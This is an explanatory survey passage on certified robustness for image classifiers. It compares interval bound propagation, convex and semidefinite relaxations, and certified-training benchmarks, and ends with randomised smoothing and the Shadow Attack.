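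Because of this difference, training on the IBP bound can raise the bound without raising the true worst-case margin. For example, if the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x), with a = 1 at the start, the IBP lower bound is 0.5 − a. Gradient descent raises this bound by lowering a, and the proof succeeds once a is below 0.5. As a falls from 1 to 0, the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5, while the true worst-case margin stays at 0.5.

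In practice, training produces both this effect and real gains. In the earlier two-layer example, two thirds of the rise in the bound was real. One way to tell the two apart is to certify the trained network with a method that wasn't used to train it.

### Certifying a network with someone else's method

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, a follow-up to their earlier certificate, compared three certificates on three digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1. They had trained the first network on their own earlier bound, which limits the network's slopes. Wong and Kolter had trained the second on their linear-programming bound, and the third came from PGD training. The third certificate was new, so none of the networks had trained on it. The table gives the share of 1,000 test digits that each certificate could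 not prove robust:

| Certificate | Network trained on the slope bound | Network trained on the linear-programming bound | Network trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Linear-programming bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| New semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| *Error under a PGD attack* | *15%* | *18%* | *9%* |

The linear-programming bound certifies only 3% of the digits for the first network, but the semidefinite bound certifies 80%, and PGD fools the network on only 15%. The network is therefore robust on between 80% and 85% of the digits, so the linear-programming result is a poor measure of its robustness. A digit that one method fails to certify may still be robust, and showing that it isn't requires a counterexample. When sound methods disagree, everything proved by the strongest one still holds.

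Raghunathan and colleagues explain why the older certificates fail on each other's networks. The linear-programming bound is exact when no neuron switches between on and off inside the region. On a typical input, 20% of the hidden neurons switch in the network trained on that bound, compared with 75% in the network trained on the slope bound. The slope bound covers every possible input, so it is loose for a network whose slopes are small only near real images.

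*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes the mutual failure reported in the first Raghunathan paper, where each method certified less than 10% of inputs on the other's network. Both papers compare the same two methods, so this probably isn't independent evidence. The 2018 paper adds that exact verifiers avoid this problem, because training affects only how long they take.

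More surprisingly, the semidefinite bound was also tighter than each older bound on the network trained for that older bound. It lowered the bound from 35% to 20% on one network and from 22% to 20% on the other, so both networks were more robust than the older bounds had established.

The new bound is tighter because it constrains neurons jointly. The equation z = ReLU(x) is equivalent to three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The method replaces every product of two values with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that holds for any values the network can produce. This links neurons that share inputs, while the linear program lets each one take its worst value independently. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, the linear-programming bound on the sum of the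 neurons' outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only as m√d + d√m.

The semidefinite certificate is too slow for training. Checking one digit took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with about five for the linear program. Maleki, Sadig and Sidibomma (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep some of the links between neurons and use slower relaxations only for the wrong classes that faster ones can't rule out. On a digit benchmark, they match the semidefinite certificate with up to 86.30% less verification time.

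Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, made a larger comparison. Two of their relaxations, DeepZ and CROWN, put each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. DeepZ uses parallel lines, while CROWN chooses either 0 or x as the lower line, whichever leaves the smaller area. The table shows one digit classifier trained in three ways, at a radius of 0.3:

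| Trained with | Certified by IBP | Certified by DeepZ | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 12.4% | 46.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepZ | 0.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 0.0% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

Certified rates range from 0% to 86.8%, but accuracy under attack varies by less than six points. IBP proves almost nothing about the DeepZ-trained network, though CROWN proves that at least 74% of its answers are robust. DeepZ does badly on the IBP-trained network, although its bounds are much tighter than IBP's on ordinary networks. One reason is that DeepZ's lower bound on a ReLU output can be negative. For an input between −1 and 1 it reaches −0.5, while IBP's lower bound is never below 0.

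The table also shows that the IBP-trained network is more robust than the CROWN-trained one, not just easier for IBP to certify. At least 86.8% of its answers are robust, compared with at most 84.3% of the CROWN-trained network's, so this conclusion doesn't depend on which verifier is used.

### What changes inside the network

An exact verifier has to consider two cases for each unstable neuron, so Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have fewer of them. They started with PGD training and added a penalty for each neuron,

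−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are interval bounds on the neuron's input. If l and u are −2 and 2, the neuron is unstable and the penalty is about 1. If they are 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and the penalty is about −1. Xiao and colleagues also tried simpler changes first: penalising the total size of the weights, setting tiny weights to zero, and removing the ReLU from neurons that were nearly always on or nearly always off. The table adds one change per row, for digits at a radius of 0.1:

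| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy against PGD | Proved robust | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970 s |
| + weight penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 22.0 s |
| + tiny weights set to zero | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 6.4 s |
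| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101.0 | 0.5 s |

The share proved robust rose from 19% to 94%, while accuracy against PGD barely changed. The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each, because verification was slow. The other rows cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes for each. For the last network, the verifier either proved robustness or found a counterexample on nearly every image, so the true robust share lies between 94.33% and 94.38%. PGD misses few failures on small digit networks, so the first network was probably about as robust as the last, and nearly all of the improvement was in how easy the network was to verify.

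These changes made more of the weights zero. Certified training also tends to switch more neurons off, because doing so narrows the intervals. In both cases the network is closer to linear within each region, so a relaxation overestimates less.

IBP bounds can be loose even when every neuron is stable. In the earlier two-layer example, both neurons were always on, but IBP did not account for the x₁ terms cancelling. With two linear layers W₁ and W₂, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP radius is |W₂||W₁|ε. They are equal only if the paths from each input to each output never cancel. IBP therefore gives tight bounds only for networks that don't rely on such cancellation.

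*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that in networks made only of linear layers, interval bounds start out looser the wider and deeper the network is, and IBP training tightens them. Experiments on ReLU networks showed the same pattern. All the IBP-based methods tightened the interval bounds and methods without IBP did not, which fits the 0.4% and 0.0% in the table above. The size of the box propagated through the network during training affected tightness more than the radius in the specification did. This helps explain SABR, whose small boxes push the network less strongly away from cancellation.

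Bounds can also be exact when some neurons are unstable, as with the earlier toy margin 0.75 + ReLU(x) − x. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use this idea in training:

1. Compute the relaxed bound and the input at which the relaxation reaches it.
2. Run the real network on that input.
3. Penalise the difference between the real margin and the relaxed one.

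If the difference is zero, the bound is exact. Zhu and colleagues note that shrinking the difference doesn't by itself raise the margin, because both numbers can fall, so the penalty has to be used with a loss that raises the bound. They found that comparing values inside the network worked better than comparing only the final margins, and the penalties raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

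### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that relaxations which treat each ReLU separately can be tightened only up to a common limit, so a better relaxation of this kind may not make all this adaptation unnecessary. The tightest convex shape around the graph of one unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The best possible bound of this kind uses the triangle for every neuron and solves the resulting linear program exactly, including for the bounds on hidden neurons. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that it applies to the dual methods, including some that had looked as if they might do better.

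The opening example has this problem. At x = 0, the triangle lets ReLU(x) take any value from 0 to 0.5. Since the linear program treats the two copies separately, one can be 0 while the other is 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, which is better than IBP's −0.5 but not above zero. Splitting on the two neurons solves the problem. The margin is 0.5 when both are off and 0.5 + x − x when both are on, which a linear bound simplifies to 0.5.

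How much the barrier matters depends on how the network was trained. For the PGD-trained digit network described earlier, Wong and Kolter's quick bound gives 71.34%, and the best bound in the family lowers this only to 61.59%, far above the exact method's 34.37%. For a network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound at a radius of 0.2, the quick bound gives 41.67%, the best bound 37.50% and the exact method 36.33%.

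Salman and colleagues therefore accept that the barrier need not prevent certified training, because training can produce networks where the relaxation is accurate. They add that tighter estimates should still improve results in every case. In training, however, tighter estimates have not always improved results.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks on five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinary digit classifier across a range of radii. One of the relaxations, hBox, works like IBP for unstable neurons but keeps the exact equation for stable ones. Their version of CROWN-IBP keeps its tighter bound until the end of training instead of switching to IBP.

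| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Sensitivity | Certified, digits at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the best result on both datasets. This is the paradox of certified training, which several groups had noticed before.

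Tightness can't be harmful in principle. If one relaxation always certifies at least as much as another, it certifies at least as many images on the looser relaxation's best network, so its own best network must be at least as good. hBox is tighter than IBP in this sense, but training with it gave worse results because gradient descent didn't find the better networks that exist for hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the output 1 + ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1. If w is at most 0, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU and gets a bound of exactly 1. If w is just above 0, CROWN switches to the line x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0. When w is below 0, the bound's slope with respect to w is zero, so gradient descent has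 no information about the drop. IBP gives a bound of 1 on both sides of the jump.

hBox has jumps too. For ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), its lower bound approaches −2 as w rises towards 1, then becomes 0 once both neurons are stable. Gradient descent therefore sees the bound getting worse as w approaches the value at which it would become exact.

The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training moves the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use lines with slope u/(u − l), where l and u themselves depend on the weights, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree rises with each further layer. For two hidden layers with M neurons in every layer, the degree can reach 6M², or 60,000 if M is 100. This is a worst case and the real curve may be much smoother, but such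 functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The best evidence for the first reason comes from Jovanović and colleagues, who deliberately damaged IBP in two ways. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In the other, the extra width jumped up and down as the interval moved but never exceeded that amount, so the bounds were always at least as tight. With an extra width of 2, the fixed version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on digits, averaged over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, so its tighter bound helped. With 300 times as many jumps, the average fell to 24.9%, and with 1,000 times as many, it was 11.3%, about the same as guessing.

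The explanation accounts for IBP's lead but not for the order of the other methods. CROWN-IBP has both faults and still beats DeepZ, which has only one. hBox also has only one, yet it comes last on CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each property matters in a given setting.

The paradox also mostly disappears at small radii. At radius 0.1, a fully connected digit network trained on DeepZ reached 92.5% certified accuracy, while one trained on IBP kept only 90.7% accuracy against PGD. The DeepZ-trained network is therefore actually more robust, and IBP's looser bound reduced robustness here.

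Attempts to get the benefits of both have had limited success. Jovanović and colleagues systematically modified the relaxations, for example by replacing CROWN's sudden switch with a gradual one. Fixing one property usually damaged another, and no modified relaxation beat IBP. Changing the training schedule worked better. The usual CROWN-IBP schedule, which finishes on IBP, reached 30.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.0% for IBP alone. On the fully connected digit network at 0.3, it reached 77.9%, compared with 74.0%. De Palma mentions later work on making tighter relaxations easier to optimise, but in 2026 still describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds during training.

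### What can a network with exact bounds compute?

Certified networks might also be less accurate because no network can express the functions they need in a form that a relaxation can bound well. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied a strict version of this question in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds match the true lowest and highest outputs on every box of inputs.

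According to an earlier proof that Baader and colleagues cite, every ReLU network that computes |x| has some box on which IBP's bounds are too loose. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1] for x between −1 and 1, but IBP gives [0, 2] because it treats both neurons as able to be 1 at once. IBP can be precise, however, for piecewise linear functions of one variable that only rise or only fall.

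Tighter relaxations can be precise for more functions. CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line and the triangle relaxation can both also be precise for any convex piecewise linear function of one variable, such as |x|. The triangle relaxation is precise for exponentially more of the networks that compute such a function, which might make a suitable network easier to find. A relaxation that bounds all the neurons in a layer together can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

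With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on something as simple as the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y both between 0 and 1.

Here x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum avoids this error. Since the triangle is the tightest shape for a single neuron, the result applies to every relaxation that treats neurons separately.

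These results still allow IBP-certifiable networks to be accurate in principle. Another theorem that Baader and colleagues cite shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with IBP bounds that are correct to within any chosen error. A robustness proof needs only a margin above zero, so a small error in the bounds is harmless. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it. These two difficulties seem to account for more of the accuracy lost in practice than a strict limit on what the networks can express.

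### What adaptation costs, and what it cannot fake

Adding the stability penalty to Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network made it easier to certify at a radius of 8/255, but may have made it less robust. Certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy against PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier found counterexamples that PGD had missed, so the penalised network's true robust share was at most 22.74%. The original network's could have been anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%.

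The 20.27% is still real because a sound relaxation must include every activation that some input produces, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Training can tighten the bound by removing the false activations that the relaxation adds, or it can move the real ones away from failure. Unlike FGSM training, which made FGSM miss real failures, it cannot make the bound miss one.

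## How robust are certified networks in current benchmarks?

For years it was hard to tell which certified training method produced the most robust networks. Running every method takes a lot of compute, so most papers copied older methods' scores from earlier papers, although the verifiers and time limits differed. Many researchers also tuned their own method only until it beat those scores.

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH (2025) to compare the methods fairly. They ran six certified training methods and two kinds of adversarial training in one codebase, on the same seven-layer network design. They measured all the certified accuracies with the same procedure, first trying bounds that are quick to compute, then running a branch-and-bound verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each image those bounds did not settle.

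Mao and colleagues retuned every method for two reasons. First, older programs often mishandled the averages that batch normalisation uses, either by computing them over only part of a batch of images or by changing them partway through an update. Correcting this made it possible to mix the ordinary loss into training, which had not been possible with some of the older programs. Second, networks trained with the published settings often overfitted, so the team penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty until performance on training and validation images roughly matched.

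Almost every method improved with the corrected code and new settings. For IBP on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The corrected code reached 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% with new ones, so most of the gain in this case came from tuning. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of code and tuning can't be separated in general, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code didn't.

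### What the scores show

The table gives some of the results, as percentages of 10,000 test images. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54 | 93.80 | 94.30 |
| Digits, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56 | 93.95 | 94.66 |
| Digits, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | about 0 | 93.83 |
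| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of test images for which nobody has either a proof or a counterexample, so it limits how many more failures an attack could find within the specification. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the gap is 3.28 points, or 328 images. If the verifier's proofs are correct, no future attack at this radius can push the network's accuracy on the test set below 64.41%. For IBP at the same radius, only 11 images are unresolved.

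For the PGD-trained network, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 0% and 72.41%. The "about 0" comes from running the verifier on the first ten test images, where it timed out on all ten. This doesn't show that the network is fragile on those images, because the verifier found no counterexamples. Ten images are also too few to be very confident that the certified accuracy is near zero. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all test images, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about once in 18 tries.

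On digits, the verifier proved that the TAPS network is robust on 93.95% of the images, while the PGD network can't be robust on more than 93.83%. The TAPS network is therefore more robust on this test set, whatever attacks people invent later. But the difference is only 12 images, and the EDAC network reached 95.02% under attack.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD training did better under attack than MTL-IBP, by 4.72 points. Certified training seems to have cost some real robustness here, as well as almost ten points of accuracy on unaltered images. This isn't certain, because 72.41% is only an upper limit for the PGD network. But AutoAttack would have to have missed failures on nearly 5% of the images to cancel the lead, and PGD training has held up well against stronger attacks in the past. (Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and a different combination of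 attacks, slightly stronger in this case, on the certified ones.)

Certified training loses more accuracy at 8/255. MTL-IBP and PGD training have about the same accuracy under attack, but the PGD network's accuracy on unaltered images is 24 points higher, and EDAC beats both under attack by more than six points. Anyone who only wants protection from known attacks would do better with adversarial training at this radius.

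The certified accuracies also depend on having a strong verifier. At 2/255, plain interval bounds certify 54.22% of the test images for the IBP-trained network but only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. For the MTL-IBP network, CROWN-IBP bounds certify 23.31%, and branch and bound certifies 64.41%. The choice between strong verifiers matters much less. In a comparison of two complete verifiers at this radius, only 15 of 10,000 images were certified by one but not the other.

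### How much newer methods have gained

Fair tuning greatly reduced some of the claimed advances. The next table shows the lead of the best newer method over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset and radius | Lead in the original papers | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

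At the two larger radii, retuning removed most of the lead over IBP. For digits, Mao and colleagues report that IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best method's before retuning and 2.48% higher afterward, in relative terms. The remaining gap may be due to chance. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% certified accuracy and TAPS 93.90%, and each method's results varied by about 0.1 points.

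At the smaller radii, the newer methods are clearly better. Mao and colleagues found that at these radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. IBP seems to push intervals to be narrower than a small radius requires. At larger radii the pattern was much less clear, and loosening the bounds could reduce certified accuracy.

### Curves instead of single scores

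Most methods have a setting that trades accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, so a single score per method depends on how that setting was chosen. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares whole trade-off curves instead. A network belongs on a method's curve if no other network from that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

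They used an automatic search that tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken far too long, so the search scored networks with cheap bounds, and only those on the resulting curve went to α,β-CROWN. The table compares one network from each curve with CTBENCH on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Method | CTBENCH: unaltered | CTBENCH: certified | Curve: unaltered | Curve: certified |
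|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP, one of the oldest methods here, improved the most. Later work had dropped its gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, and Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring this shift was important. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 35.97% to 39.75%, and its certified accuracy rose from 27.73% to 30.67%.

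At small radii, SABR generally gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the combined curve. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

One of the SABR networks on these curves reached 81.96% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to the averages of 81.59% and 64.43% that De Palma reported for distillation in 2026. SABR dates from 2022, so careful tuning can improve results about as much as several years of new methods. Melis and colleagues call AD-CERT, the other distillation method, state of the art, but they mean certified accuracy alone, since De Palma's method is still more accurate on unaltered images.

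The search may have missed some good networks. For ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the ranking by fast bounds had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by the complete verifier. This isn't surprising, because fast bounds can hardly certify MTL-IBP networks.

### Luck in the random seed

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings give different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this affects certified accuracy. They trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, stopping each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image.

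Ordinary accuracy was almost identical across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao find the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness unconvincing because they are at most 9.85 points and are given without confidence intervals.

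This conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, with nothing in the loss to make them robust or easy to verify. Certified training makes the results much more consistent. Across three seeds, the largest standard deviation in CTBENCH's certified accuracies was 0.68 points, and Kaulen and colleagues found at most 0.5. An eight-point lead over IBP is therefore well beyond this variation, while a lead of 0.13 points could be due to chance.

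A retrained copy of an ordinary network won't necessarily match the certified accuracy of the original. Some of the variation between copies may reflect how easily the verifier handles each one, since a timeout counts against certified accuracy just as a counterexample does.

### Checks that time out

Tuning has also produced networks that are harder to verify. Kaulen contributed a task set called Challenging Certified Training to the 2026 verification competition. It is based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, including the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 described earlier. Of those two, the standard-width network has higher accuracy on unaltered images and higher certified accuracy than every certified network in CTBENCH's results for that radius.

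As Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN first checked 10,000 test images for each network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts alone add up to almost 35 days of running time. Their effect on the scores depends on the radius:

| Network (standard width) | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
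| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 2/255, the newest certified network is robust on at most 72.62% of images. This is slightly above the PGD network's 72.41% under attack in CTBENCH, so the certified network may be just as robust. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the certified share by at most 1.34 points. The network classifies more than 20% of images correctly even though a counterexample exists within that radius, and only better training can fix those.

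The competition used 60 of these checks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out before. The tools had about six minutes per check on average. The winning tool solved 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11, and the runner-up solved 33.

Long time limits may not be necessary for comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the trade-off curves unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of continuing to raise time limits to certify a few more images.

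### Different methods fail on the same images

Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks the verifier could certify on each test image. For handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3, it certified all six on 9,180 images and none on 452. If the networks failed independently, the expected numbers would be 6,816 and 0. Networks of different sizes also fail on many of the same images. The verifier failed to certify a five-layer IBP network on 771 digits and a seven-layer one on 620. It failed to certify both on 526 digits, compared with 48 expected by chance.

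Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are simply harder than others, and that training might work better if it started with the easy ones. This fits the digit results well. It also means that adding a second certified network as a backup would help less than expected from the individual scores.

The overlap is less complete on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the verifier certified at least one of the six networks on 4,794 of the 10,000 test images (47.94%), although no single network exceeds 35.41%. Another method can therefore certify many of the images that one network fails on. However, combining the networks wouldn't simply give 47.94%, because two networks could have valid certificates for different answers on the same image.

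### From training images to new ones

Proofs about training images almost never cover test images, so each test image needs its own proof. Training can only make these proofs more likely to succeed, by giving the network properties that hold near new images as well as near training images.

The certified accuracies above all come from test images, so these habits carry over to a useful degree, though not completely. Mao and colleagues saw overfitting with published settings, and the effect of their weight penalty gives a rough idea of the problem. For IBP, a suitable penalty raised certified test accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.04% to 19.82% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reduced it, perhaps because training at a large radius already restricts the network heavily. CTBENCH gives no certified accuracy for training images, so it doesn't show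 how large the remaining gap between training and test images is.

Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their settings. They did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. Someone who tries hundreds of settings and keeps the best will favour those that happen to suit these images, so the score is no longer a fair estimate for new images, although the proofs remain valid.

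Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, setting aside a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The resulting curves were always worse than those from tuning on the test images at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Some of the difference may arise because setting images aside can leave fewer for training.

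Even without this problem, a test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of certified accuracy. At 64.41%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63.5% to 65.3%. Many reported leads are smaller than this, although comparing two networks on the same images removes some of the uncertainty.

Le and Cao tested whether networks that score higher on some images also score higher on new ones. They split their 100 test images in half and compared the ten networks' certified accuracies on the two halves. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the higher-scoring networks really were better. For the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.311 at one radius. At that radius the networks typically differed by only about six images in 100, so halves of 50 may be too small to show which ones are better.

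All of this assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. Mao and colleagues also tested their digit networks on MNIST-C, which alters the digits in 15 ways that training didn't include. They measured ordinary accuracy, without proofs, as a fraction of each network's accuracy on clean images. Certified training generally helped with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation. Both certified and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed. A change in brightness can change every pixel by much more than ε, so the specification doesn't cover it.

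Results on altered CIFAR-10 pictures were similar, but measuring accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on clean pictures favors networks that start low. A certified network that gets 54.28% of clean pictures right would get only 54.28% of altered ones right even if it lost no accuracy. The ordinary network in CTBENCH starts at 91.27%, so it could lose 40% of its accuracy and still do slightly better. Among the certified networks, certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with performance on altered pictures.

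## Which attacks got past certified defences, and what did they break?

If a certificate is correct, no attack can change the network's answer inside the certified region. Researchers have still published attacks on certified defences, and some call the defences broken. Most of these attacks move the image out of the region the certificate was meant to protect. Others stay inside it but change what the image shows, so the protected answer becomes the wrong one. None of them made a certificate false, which would require something like a rounding error in the verifier.

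### Randomised smoothing

Many of these attacks target randomised smoothing, which can certify networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to turn any classifier into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with the original network.
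3. Return the most common answer.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the most common class gets a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up gets p_B, the answer cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. R measures distance differently from ε. It limits the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

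Suppose σ is 0.5, and 84% of the noisy copies are classified as "dog" and 16% as "wolf". Φ⁻¹ is about 1 for the first share and −1 for the second, so R is about 0.5. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how far the share for "dog" can fall. Cohen and colleagues prove that a change of size d cannot push that share below Φ(1 − d/σ), which is 69% for a change of 0.25 and 50% for 0.5. They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

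The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for networks of any size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one smoothed classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The program has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so there is a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that a certificate is false.

The formula for R doesn't include the correct label. A large radius means that the classifier gives most of the noisy copies the same label, and that label can be wrong.

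### Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this. Their Shadow Attack does not limit the size of the change to an image, but penalises changes that people notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and large shifts in colour. The result tends to look like soft shading. The attack also searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong class. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a picture of a black swan "hook" and gave the answer a large certified radius.

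The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for attack images with wrong labels:

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

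On CIFAR-10, the misclassified attack images had larger certified radii than the natural images. This makes sense because the attack optimises each image for agreement among its noisy copies, and natural photographs are not optimised for this. The ImageNet results are mixed. At the two higher noise levels, the natural images had clearly larger radii, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation.

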